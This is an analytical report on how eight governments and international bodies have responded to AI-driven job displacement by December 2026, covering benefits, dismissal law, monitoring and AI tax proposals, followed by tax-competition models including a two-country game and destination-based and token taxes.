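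When governments act separately, they may also reject policies because they fear losing firms. These decisions leave little for historians to study, because no factory moves. Massachusetts legislators considered a bill for unemployment insurance in 1916, nearly twenty years before the federal tax removed the risk of acting first. A count of firms that left Massachusetts would not include the workers who went without benefits in the meantime.

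## What governments have done about AI and jobs by December 2026

A worker whose employer replaced them with AI in December 2026 could usually claim only what the law offered anyone who lost a job. In the United States, Britain, France, China, South Korea, India and the Philippines, the main unemployment benefit predated ChatGPT. Singapore introduced its own in 2025, but it covered all causes of job loss. Governments had put most of their new effort into research, AI courses and draft laws. None of these eight countries had introduced an AI tax.

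### Official views and measures in force

The first table compares what officials had said about AI and jobs and how they were watching for job losses. It uses France as the example of an EU member state, because EU countries run their own benefit systems and write most of their own dismissal rules.

| Country | Official view | Main monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Firms using AI may hire fewer graduates for a while (White House adviser, November 2025) | National surveys; a research hub planned in July 2025 |
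| Britain | "Little evidence" that employers are replacing workers (labour ministry, November 2026) | AI Economics Institute, since June 2026 |
| France | Too early to determine the total effect (Treasury, 2026) | Treasury and central bank studies |
| China | AI will affect jobs and needs a policy response (employment ministry, January 2026) | Employment risk assessments, called for in August 2025 |
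| South Korea | Youth job losses are concentrated in AI-exposed industries (central bank, October 2025) | Central bank studies of administrative records |
| India | Technology services could lose 2 million jobs or gain 4 million by 2031 (government think tank, October 2025) | Monthly labour force survey, since 2025 |
| Singapore | Jobs will change and the state will help people move (Budget, February 2026) | Compulsory notices of redundancies |
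| Philippines | AI is mainly a source of growth, with retraining for exposed workers (trade department, July 2024) | Compulsory notices of dismissals |

Britain's labour ministry and the Indian think tank could both be right, because the ministry was describing the present and the think tank was describing 2031.

The measures in the second table were all in force by December 2026.

| Country | Income support after dismissal | Training | Dismissing someone whose work AI can do |
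|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State insurance, up to 26 weeks in most states | Federal grants to states | Legal; 60 days' notice of mass layoffs |
| Britain | About £95 a week for six months, then means-tested help | Free AI courses for adults | Legal as redundancy; consultation if 20 or more jobs go |
| France | About 57% of former pay or more, for up to 18 months under age 55 | Personal training accounts | Legal, after an attempt to redeploy the worker |
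| China | Less than the minimum wage, for up to 24 months | Subsidised courses | AI alone is not enough reason, according to recent rulings |
| South Korea | 60% of former pay, within limits, for four to nine months | Training vouchers | Legal if there is an urgent business need; 50 days' consultation |
| India | Half of former pay for up to 90 days, for lower-paid insured workers | Subsidised online courses | Needs government permission in large factories, mines and plantations |
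| Singapore | Up to S$6,000 over six months, for lower and middle earners | S$4,000 credit from age 40 | Legal; notice to the ministry within five working days |
| Philippines | Half of former pay, within limits, for up to two months | State technical courses | Legal, with a month's notice and severance pay |

The British benefit is worth about an eighth of the median full-time wage, so a displaced office worker is far better protected in France than in Britain. But unemployment insurance and dismissal law don't help graduates who never get a first job, because they have no former pay to insure and no employer has dismissed them. AI seems to have harmed this group most so far. Britain's means-tested Universal Credit does cover them, paying about £340 a month to a single adult under 25.

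South Korea came closest to an AI tax in 2017, when it reduced a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it cut a subsidy rather than adding a tax. The European Parliament rejected a proposal to consider a robot tax in the same year. Singapore, by contrast, subsidises AI spending. Its 2026 Budget lets a company deduct four times what it spends on AI from its taxable profit, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year. At the 17% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that spends the full S$50,000 saves S$34,000 in tax, about two-thirds of what it spent.

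### Britain

In November 2026 the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked the Department for Work and Pensions about cabinet discussions on AI and entry-level jobs. The minister Andrew Western replied on 16 November that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", but that the government was monitoring expected trends, including in entry-level jobs (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026).

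Western's statement does not answer a question about entry-level jobs, because a firm can halve its intake of trainees without replacing any of its workers. Researchers had already found effects on young people's hiring in Britain similar to those in the United States. His statement can therefore be true and still leave MPs with the wrong impression. According to UK Parliament, he had answered a question about job displacement on 8 September with almost the same list of measures, but without the sentence about evidence. The government therefore became more explicit about its doubts while evidence about hiring accumulated.

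Western's main example of preparation was the AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and the technology department set up in June. Its chair is Simon Johnson, the economist who wrote about the handloom weavers with Daron Acemoglu. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI) prospectus* lists questions relevant to technological unemployment, such as which workers gain or lose and how AI divides income between capital and labour. The institute does not set policy, so it can shorten the recognition lag but not the response lag.

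The AI Economics Institute's usefulness will depend on its data. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) reports that more than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share information on how they use AI, and that LinkedIn will supply data on skills and hiring. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate. All these companies are taking part voluntarily, so one that expects embarrassing results can share less. The tax authority's monthly payroll records, which cover nearly every employee in Britain, would be much harder to distort. So far, the institute has agreed only to explore which tax data could be used for research. The payroll records also don't include occupations, so the institute would have to link them to another source before repeating the Stanford payroll study.

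Western put the institute's funding at £23 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes £10 million a year, or about 30 pence per worker, for studying how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The same package gives an extra £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* also announced more than £200 million to help companies adopt AI. The government is therefore paying to speed up a change whose effects on employment it has only begun to measure. The sums do not prove that ministers care little about jobs, since economists cost less than laboratories.

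Training is the UK government's largest programme by number of people. Every adult can take free AI courses, and the government hopes to train 10 million workers by 2030. *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* also announces £27 million to connect people with local technology jobs and create traineeships. Short courses may help employees keep jobs that now involve AI, but they don't create vacancies for people firms no longer need.

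Officials elsewhere in government had considered much worse outcomes. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which is not a statement of policy, describes five possible futures and scores them from 1 to 5 on several scales. Across four of them, better AI does not always mean more job displacement.

| Scenario | AI capability | Labour displacement | What happens to workers |
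|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Losses mostly affect junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Firms cut many junior jobs; most people find work, often at lower pay |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 2 | Many new roles appear; unemployment stays stable |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Only half of those replaced find new work |

AI is weaker in Open Frontier than in Augmented Growth but displaces more people, because firms use it to replace junior staff rather than to increase output. In the fifth scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work and displacement is widespread. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, while much of the profit goes to American AI companies. Tax revenue from wages falls as spending on benefits rises.

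The Government Office for Science did not estimate how likely each scenario is, so ministers can use the scenarios to test whether existing plans would still work, but not to decide whether a large programme is worth its expected cost. Freedman (2026), in *What's Plan B?*, argues that one important plan, the former minister Alan Milburn's recent report on youth unemployment, would fail this test because it assumes that plenty of jobs will be available and has no alternative if AI removes them. Freedman, not the government, estimates that youth unemployment could reach between 30% and 40% in the Transformation Economy scenario.

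Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. He abolished the technology department, about six weeks after it had helped launch the AI Economics Institute, and made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs, "I had to be persuaded to appoint an AI Minister in the Cabinet." He said he was now "extremely relieved" that he had, because the issue had become much more prominent during his four months in office.

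This is unusually candid evidence of a delay in recognising AI, though mainly its general importance rather than its effect on jobs. Burnham spoke that day about cyberattacks and AI systems that might improve themselves without human control. On the same day Liz Kendall, who had been technology minister before him, wrote that AI's effect on jobs was arguably "more immediate and pressing" than the existential risks that dominated public debate. Freedman reports a last-minute effort to add AI policies to the government's ten-year plan.

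Burnham's government also asks for less proof that AI systems are dangerous than that AI threatens jobs. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". The institute said it was highly uncertain, but Burnham still asked for urgent international action. There is a reasonable case for treating the two risks differently, since losing control of AI could be irreversible, whereas a government can compensate people who lose work. But late evidence is a problem for employment too, because workers who lose a career can earn less for many years.

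### The United States

In November 2025 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said there might be "quiet time in the labor market" because AI made existing employees so productive that firms did not need to hire new graduates. His explanation fits the payroll evidence better than the British statement made a year later. But he was describing a possible pause, and the administration has not treated it as a lasting loss of jobs.

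National job totals have given the White House little lasting reason to change its view. PBS News' *U.S. continues to generate jobs, yet inflation is eroding Americans' spending power* (2026) reported a surprisingly large gain of 165,000 jobs in October. After jobs fell slightly in November, Hassett publicly defended the figures. *Trump Goon Throws Him Under the Bus Over Bad Jobs Figures* (von Lehe, 2026), a hostile account, describes this as damage control.

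The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised a research hub at the Department of Labor and support for rapid retraining. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Garekar in 2026 that the administration had done little to encourage retraining and had cut federal training programmes. The plan will help displaced workers much less if the agencies that would carry it out are shrinking.

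*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 announced job cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because the total fell. Insurers and makers of consumer products have joined technology companies in citing AI. Some companies may cite it because it reflects better on them than other reasons would, but Congress now has figures to debate.

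Members of Congress have proposed several responses, none of which had become law.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Warner's reporting bill | November 2025 | Make large employers report AI's effects on layoffs and hiring |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | June 2026 | Put a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock into a public fund |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | Tax the industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net |
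| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | Extend unemployment benefits and cover more workers |

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the wealth fund. In June, President Trump was also preparing to discuss public stakes in AI companies with their leaders, so shared ownership has supporters in both parties. Senator Mark Kelly proposed the industry tax, which would pay into an "AI Horizon Fund". His office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists endorsements from the Teamsters union, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and others. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bipartisan push for better statistics. This is probably the easiest of these ideas to pass, because lawmakers can support it without taking a position on how AI is affecting jobs.

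Senator Ron Wyden's unemployment bill would raise the maximum length of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes this as a doubling. The extension would be automatic, so nobody would have to prove that AI was the cause. But the trigger suits a sudden recession much better than gradual displacement. In a labour force of 170 million, unemployment would have to rise by about 7.7 million people to go from 4% to 8.5%. If AI removed 30,000 more jobs a month than it created and everyone kept looking for work, that would take 21 years. Economists who forecast the effects of rapid AI progress expected unemployment of only 6%, because many people would stop looking for work. The bill's minimum standards and wider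 coverage would therefore probably help people displaced by AI more than the longer benefits would.

States have moved faster than Congress to collect information about AI's effects on jobs. Giella counts three that require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. New York's legislature has gone further with the AI Labor Information Act, which would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce. These reports could reveal cancelled hiring as well as layoffs. In August, the bill's sponsors urged the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, but reporting requirements are a less obvious target than rules about how companies build AI.

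### France and the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems that employers use to recruit and manage people, but it does not stop employers from replacing people with AI. Older laws matter more for displacement, such as a 1998 directive that requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large redundancies, whatever the cause. The European Commission also planned to propose a law on job quality in late 2026.

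French law allows employers to dismiss workers because of technological change, but they must first try to adapt the worker's skills or find them another post in the company. Employers must also consult the elected staff committee before introducing important new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had started using them before the consultation ended. The consultation requirement gives employees time to negotiate, but the committee cannot veto the technology.

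France thus protects workers much more strongly than the United States does, though its government has no firmer view about AI. The protection comes from rules that previous governments wrote for other reasons, and it helps new graduates looking for permanent contracts much less than people who already have jobs.

### China

Chinese tribunals have ruled more directly on AI and dismissal than those of most countries. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published a model case about a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection and dismissed him, citing a major change in the "objective circumstances" of his contract. The arbitrators rejected this argument, holding that the company had chosen to adopt AI and so could not treat the result as an event beyond its control, like a natural disaster.

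A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case publicised in the spring of 2026. A technology company wanted AI to take over a quality supervisor's work and offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. He refused and the company dismissed him. The court found the dismissal unlawful and did not accept the lower-paid post as a reasonable alternative.

Employers can still replace workers with AI under these rulings, although news reports often presented them as a ban. An employer can agree terms with the worker, offer a comparable job or let a fixed-term contract expire. An unlawful dismissal usually costs the employer two months' pay for each year of service, twice the ordinary severance, and some companies may decide to pay it. Chinese courts also do not have to follow model cases.

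Chinese law may give a company a clearer legal route for dismissing a whole department than for dismissing one person from it. The Labour Contract Law allows a company to dismiss 20 or more people, or a tenth of its staff, after a "major technological innovation", if it still has too many workers after changing their contracts. The company must consult the workers or their union and report its plan to the authorities.

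China's employment ministry announced in January 2026 that it would prepare a policy document on AI's effects on jobs. The policy has to work alongside the national AI Plus plan, which aims for use of AI agents and devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan also tells officials to assess employment risks and steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. China has thus accepted in advance that displacement may need a response, while setting adoption targets that could bring displacement sooner.

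China's published statistics may make technological unemployment harder to recognise for outsiders than for Chinese officials. In August 2023 the government stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate after it passed 21%. It resumed five months later with a measure that leaves out students. There are good reasons to exclude students, but the break in the series makes it hard to compare young people's job prospects before and after AI spread.

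### South Korea, India, Singapore and the Philippines

The Bank of Korea reported in October 2025 that South Korea had lost 211,000 jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 over three years, 208,000 of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Jobs held by people in their fifties grew over the same period, including in exposed industries, much as in the American payroll data. South Korea's shrinking young population could explain a fall in the total, but it does not easily explain why nearly all the losses were in exposed industries.

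South Korean politicians have encouraged automation. When Hyundai's union said in January 2026 that no humanoid robots should enter its factories without its agreement, President Lee Jae-myung replied that society could not avoid the change and had to adapt. But the government has also strengthened the union's bargaining position through a law that took effect in March, which widened workers' right to strike over business decisions that affect their working conditions.

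India's NITI Aayog, the government think tank whose forecast appears above, thinks the outcome for technology services depends mainly on how quickly workers learn new skills. In February 2026 the finance minister announced a committee whose tasks include studying AI's effects on jobs. The government's Economic Survey had already raised the possibility of taxing profits that companies make by replacing labour, but did not make it policy.

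India's new labour codes took effect in November 2025. They require an employer to pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each worker it makes redundant, and the fund passes the money to the worker. The codes also let employers with up to 300 workers make layoffs without official permission, where the previous limit was 100. This rule covers factories, mines and plantations, but not the software offices and call centres where AI may have its largest early effects.

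Singapore lets companies cut jobs fairly freely and spends public money on helping people into new ones. It pays up to S$6,000 to people who lose their jobs involuntarily, earned no more than S$5,000 a month, and keep looking for work or training. Many displaced bank employees and programmers will have earned too much to qualify. People aged 40 and over can also get a monthly allowance while they take long courses. This is unusual, and it is valuable because mid-career workers often cannot afford to stop earning.

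The Philippines has the most explicit dismissal rule. Its Labor Code lists "the installation of labor-saving devices" as a valid reason to dismiss someone. The employer must notify the worker and the labour department a month ahead and pay at least one month's wages for each year of service. If the reason is preventing financial losses, the minimum is generally half as much. But the law was written for machines inside a Philippine workplace. If an American bank replaces its Manila call-centre contractor with AI, the contractor has lost a customer without installing anything, so it may be able to dismiss its staff at the lower rate.

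### What governments have agreed together

International agreements on AI and jobs are old, weak or voluntary. Under the OECD's 2019 AI principles, governments should prepare for labour market changes and support displaced workers. The G20 endorsed principles based on them that year, so the United States, China and India have all accepted the general aim. The G7's labour ministers adopted an action plan on AI at work in 2024. None of these texts specifies how much support a displaced worker should get, or what happens to a government that provides none.

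The ILO has a much more specific treaty, its 1982 convention on dismissal, which few people mention in debates about AI. It requires employers who plan job cuts for technological reasons to inform workers' representatives and give them a chance to consult, and to notify the authorities of larger cuts. About 35 countries have ratified it, including France but not the United States, Britain, China, South Korea, India, Singapore or the Philippines. Governments could coordinate one part of their response by ratifying the convention.

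The ILO's newer work is mostly research and rules for particular kinds of job. In 2025 it estimated that one in four workers worldwide worked in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. It has been negotiating standards for platform work, such as ride-hailing, where software assigns tasks and can lock workers out of their accounts. The standards would affect how algorithms manage workers, but not whether AI replaces them.

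The IMF and the OECD advise governments and compare their records. In 2024 IMF economists recommended stronger unemployment insurance and better taxation of capital income, but advised against special taxes on AI because they could slow productivity growth. A country can ignore this advice without direct penalty. At India's AI summit in February 2026, leading AI companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use their systems, partly to inform policy on jobs. The data could help governments detect change if the companies publish enough detail.

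Recent summits have concentrated on AI safety and who should set the rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of the two companies proposed the coalition at a private lunch during the G7 summit at Évian in June. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum for testing AI. Neither proposal dealt with displaced workers. Canada supported the coalition, but the meeting produced no binding commitments.

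In September the United States, which held the G20 presidency, asked members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that the United States was objecting to institutions that could write rules, whatever the rules. Canada wanted a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot compel its members, and the request would not prevent a joint statement on retraining at the Miami summit in December. But it would make a permanent G20 body on AI and employment very unlikely under the American presidency.

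The United States has also opposed new UN efforts on AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing it. The panel can assess AI's economic effects, including its effects on work, but it cannot set policy. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public and is kept from bad actors. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham presents them as the start of a conversation, so members could still add employment. As proposed, the compact concerns safety, and a country could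 comply with all four guardrails without helping people who lose their jobs.

### Recognition, instruments and local conditions

The clearest contrast in recognising AI's effect on jobs is between South Korea and Britain. The Bank of Korea published an estimate of youth job losses in exposed industries, while a British minister answered a question about entry-level jobs by citing a lack of job replacement. Their incentives differ, however, because a central bank can publish an uncomfortable finding without having to fund the response. South Korea's labour policy has changed much less than the bank's findings might suggest.

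None of the eight governments had clearly recognised lasting technological unemployment under the stricter rule, which requires a minister to acknowledge both a job loss and its cause. Given the evidence available, not recognising it was defensible for total employment. It was harder to defend for young people's hiring, where Hassett had described a plausible mechanism a year before the British answer.

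France and the United States differ mainly in their policies. Officials in both countries thought AI's overall effect on jobs was limited or uncertain, but a displaced French worker in their forties could draw unemployment benefits for about three times as long as most Americans. China and Singapore both expect disruption and promote AI, but China's courts place more of the cost on employers, while Singapore's government pays for retraining and leaves companies free to cut jobs.

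Some differences between national policies suit local conditions. South Korea's workforce is shrinking, so robots may fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant. In Singapore, foreigners hold more than a third of jobs, and the government can issue fewer work permits when demand for labour falls. This protects citizens but passes part of the unemployment to foreign workers' home countries. Most Indian workers have no formal employment contract, so stricter dismissal rules would reach few of them, but public works or cash payments could reach more.

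A useful test of a policy is whether the government would keep it if every other country adopted it too. South Korea probably would, because its population would still be ageing. The Philippines might not, because it depends on foreign customers and has reason to fear that strict rules would send call-centre work elsewhere. Britain's aim of adopting AI faster than the rest of the G7 fails the test, because only one of the seven can be the fastest.

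## Models of countries acting alone or together

If every G7 country cuts its taxes to attract AI companies, none becomes more attractive than the others, and all collect less money. Ministers can foresee this and still cut, because a country that keeps its taxes up while the others cut loses companies to them. Economists have built formal models of this kind of competition since the 1980s, at first with towns and American states in mind. The models help show which policies governments need to agree on and which they can adopt alone.

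### Why competing governments spend too little

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, imagine many identical places that share a fixed stock of capital, such as machines and buildings. Capital moves freely, but people stay where they are. Each government pays for public services by taxing the capital within its borders. A higher tax drives some capital away, which shrinks the tax base and lowers local incomes. Each government therefore provides fewer services than its residents would choose if capital could not leave.

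Wilson, in *Theories of Tax Competition*, surveys the research that followed and expresses the result as:

- *MB* = *MC* ÷ (1 − *τε*)

Here *MB* is the value residents place on one more unit of public services, and *MC* is its cost. *τ* is the tax's share of the price firms pay to use capital, and *ε* is the percentage by which capital in the country falls when that price rises by 1%. If the tax is a fifth of the price and *ε* is 2, the government stops spending when another dollar would still give residents $1.67 of value, so it would reject a retraining scheme worth $1.50 for each dollar spent.

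Capital that leaves one country goes to others, which can tax it. Each government ignores this gain to its neighbours, so all of them set taxes too low. If they raised taxes together, owners could not avoid the tax by moving their capital, so they would bear all of it. This last result assumes that the total amount of capital is fixed, which is unrealistic for AI because companies are still building data centres and might build fewer if every country taxed them.

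Wilson covers only models with full employment, but points out that unemployment may give governments another reason to compete for capital, because it also brings jobs. The pressure to cut taxes may therefore be strongest when machines are displacing many workers and governments most need the revenue.

Zodrow and Mieszkowski also found that a government free to charge every resident a flat tax would not tax capital at all. In their model, public services suffer because governments rely on taxing capital, which can move elsewhere.

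### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries each have AI profits of 100 a year and can tax them at 10%. If both do, companies gain nothing by moving, and each country collects 10. If only one does, 40 of its 100 in profits moves to the other country. Each unit of profit that moves also takes 0.3 units of other benefits, such as wages and orders for local suppliers. The country that taxes alone collects 6 but loses benefits of 12, a net loss of 6, while the other gains 12.

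| | B taxes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A taxes | A 10, B 10 | A −6, B 12 |
| A does not | A 12, B −6 | A 0, B 0 |

A is better off not taxing whatever B does, because it gets 12 rather than 10 if B taxes, and 0 rather than −6 if B does not. The same is true for B, so neither taxes and each gets 0 instead of 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to tax will not solve it, since each country would gain by breaking it. An agreement needs a penalty of more than 2 for a country that fails to tax.

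Now suppose each unit carries only 0.2 of other benefits. A country that taxes alone ends up with −2 and the other gains 8. If B taxes, A now prefers to tax as well, because it gets 10 by taxing and 8 by not taxing. Each country will tax if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. A treaty without penalties could be enough to get both to tax, provided the governments believe each other.

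In this example, a country gains by taxing alone if the other benefits are below 0.15, trust is enough between 0.15 and 0.25, and above 0.25 an agreement needs penalties. Governments therefore need to know what actually moves. Keen and Konrad, in *The theory of international tax competition and coordination*, stress the difference between moving productive capital and shifting profits on paper. A factory takes many jobs with it, while a data centre takes fewer because it needs little staff once it is running. If a company transfers only a software patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, hardly any jobs move, and the country that taxes alone keeps nearly all of its 6.

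Shifting profits on paper creates a different problem, because a small country can gain by staying out of any agreement. If its own AI profits are 2, a 10% tax raises 0.2. If it lowers the rate to 2% and attracts another 40 in profits from abroad, it taxes a total of 42 and raises 0.84. The global minimum tax is meant to remove this advantage.

The game leaves out losses to the AI companies' owners. These losses matter little to a government if the owners are foreign, but a great deal if they are its own citizens.

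### Taxing where the buyer is

A destination-based tax is charged where a company's customers are, so the company cannot avoid it by relocating. If companies make profits of 100 from each country's customers, a country that alone imposes a 10% tax collects 10 and loses nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to impose the tax regardless of what the other does. The need for coordination depends on the type of tax as well as the number of countries.

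*Destination-Based Cash Flow Taxation* sets out a full version of this idea. A company pays tax on its domestic sales but not on its exports, and deducts its domestic costs, including investment, in the year it pays them. In principle, the tax does not distort how much companies invest or where, and it gives countries little reason to undercut each other's tax rates. But it raises serious administrative and legal difficulties.

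The tax may not be as stable as this suggests. *On the Incentive Compatibility of Universal Adoption of Destination-Based Cash Flow Taxation* (Gresik and Bond, 2021) finds that when two countries have both adopted it, each can safely choose its own tax rate, but at least one would gain by making its deduction for investment less generous. *Tax policy competition under destination-based taxation* (Beyer and Gresik, 2025) finds that competing countries may settle on a partial deduction or none at all. Countries could therefore set their own tax rates, but would still need an enforceable agreement about what companies can deduct.

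Adopting the tax alone can also harm other countries. Tax Notes, discussing a plan by Republicans in the US House of Representatives, argues that the tax would end tax-driven relocation and profit shifting if every country adopted it, but would have different effects if only the United States did. When a country stops taxing profits according to where companies record them, companies have a reason to record profits there. Countries with ordinary profit taxes then lose revenue and may retaliate. If the retaliation costs the first country more than 10, it is better off not acting alone.

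### Robots, computing power, tokens or spending

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, classify the proposed AI taxes by what they would really fall on. They begin with a future in which AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages would then raise little. The most they could bring in, as a share of national output, is:

- (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *e*(1 − *a*))

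Here *a* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *e* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If *e* is 0.5, the maximum falls from 50% of output to 18% as capital's share of income rises from a third to 80%. The amount in dollars could still rise if AI made the economy grow enough.

Taxes on spending would replace taxes on wages. A constant 25% sales tax works like a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, because people pay it when they spend money from any source. It does not discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a sales tax would have to be about 37.5% to raise as much as all current US taxes combined.

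Korinek and Lockwood are more cautious about taxes on robots and computing power, which make productive equipment more expensive. They would keep these taxes mainly for a distant future in which AI systems use much of what the economy produces for their own purposes, so that taxing human spending no longer raises enough. One exception is that a robot tax might encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but this only works while human labour is still valuable.

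Their model has a single economy, so it does not deal with competition between countries. The table combines their classification with the lesson of the two-country game.

| Tax | What it falls on | What could leave | Can one country act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Equipment | Factories and their jobs | Risky |
| Compute tax | Equipment | Data centres, with few permanent jobs | Depends on how easily they can move |
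| Token tax where the model runs | AI services, including exports | The computing | Risky |
| Token tax where the user is | Households' spending on AI | Little | Yes |
| Profit tax | Profits recorded in the country | Mostly profits on paper | Partly |
| General consumption tax | Household spending | Little | Yes |

Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity data centres use. They warn that taxing data centres' electricity or water may lead companies to look for places with lower taxes, including abroad. A place with good cables, cheap power and many existing data centres can probably charge higher taxes than its rivals before companies leave.

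The taxes that a country can safely adopt alone do little to slow displacement. Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes only to final consumers, as value-added tax does, so an accountancy firm that replaced its clerks with AI would not pay them. The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose has to fall on that firm, which then competes with foreign firms that don't pay it. The government could add an equivalent charge to imports, but no official can tell how much AI went into a set of accounts from abroad. A government can therefore raise revenue alone, but to slow displacement in industries open to foreign competition, it needs its trading partners to tax automation too.

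*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, paid to the country where people use the AI. The tax would be a percentage of what the supplier charges, and the cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. A percentage is much safer than a fixed charge per token. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports a critic's estimate that the price of a token has fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed charge that began at 10% of the price would be 20 times the price a year later.

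Irwin and colleagues also exempt business use, which limits how much the tax can raise. A 10% tax on a $20 monthly subscription brings in $24 a year. If an office worker's job generated $20,000 a year in taxes, replacing that revenue would take more than 800 subscriptions. People who run free models on their own computers would pay nothing, which Irwin and colleagues list as a problem for further research. A general consumption tax has a much larger base and does not require counting tokens.

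In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a reply to a draft of their paper, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) thinks governments are better prepared for such a shift than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. He points out that most rich countries already have value-added taxes and that taxes on capital are common too. He worries more about people who lose their careers and about whether the public will still see the economic system as legitimate. If he is right about legitimacy, taxing spending may not be enough, because voters may also want the owners of AI companies to pay. That would mean taxing capital, which depends more on cooperation between countries than taxing spending does.

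Some profit taxes are harder to escape than others. Korinek and Lockwood would heavily tax rents, the returns above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, because the investment would go ahead anyway. But a company can avoid such a tax by recording its rents in another country. The International Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026) examines this problem in oil and mining after several governments introduced windfall taxes in 2022. It recommends taxing a company's combined worldwide profits or the rise in its market value, because neither changes when the company moves profits between subsidiaries.

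Suppose a country accounts for 3% of an AI company's sales and applies its profit tax to 3% of the company's worldwide profits. The company cannot lower this tax by moving its patents, so the country can act alone. But another country may already tax the same profits under a different rule. Coordination would then be useful mainly to prevent double taxation, which companies and their home governments have strong reasons to oppose.

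A government can also share in AI profits without taxing them. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public funds that buy shares in AI companies. A country with no AI industry of its own could buy shares listed abroad without asking any other government, although it would pay the market price and could lose money.

### What happens to revenue when profits go abroad

These choices matter to governments because AI could reduce their revenue even while the economy grows. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a study by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues for the non-profit Windfall Trust, simulates an average OECD country under six scenarios. Total revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower. The cost of supporting displaced workers raises the loss to as much as 28%.

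Suppose, for example, that an office worker costs an employer $60,000 a year and a third of that goes to the government in taxes, which is about the share Wossnig gives as typical for the OECD. AI then does the same work for $20,000, half of which is profit for the AI supplier, taxed at 25%. The worker finds no other job and receives $15,000 in support.

| Who does the work | Tax collected | After support for the worker |
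|---|---|---|
| The worker | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| AI from a domestic supplier | $12,500 | −$2,500 |
| AI from a foreign supplier | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| AI from a foreign supplier, with the saving passed on to customers | $0 | −$15,000 |

When the supplier is abroad, the country loses the right to tax its profits. In the last row, cheaper services leave customers $40,000 better off, and the government recovers some money when they spend the savings on other things. But this gain does not pay for unemployment benefits unless the government finds another way to tax those customers.

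Adrian Brown, chief executive of the Windfall Trust, estimated at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that revenue would fall by 3% to 4% if AI displaced 30% of workers over ten years. He put the fall at about 8% after counting profits that move abroad (bangkokbiznews, *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ*, 2026). In this scenario, profits moving abroad would reduce revenue about as much as the job losses.

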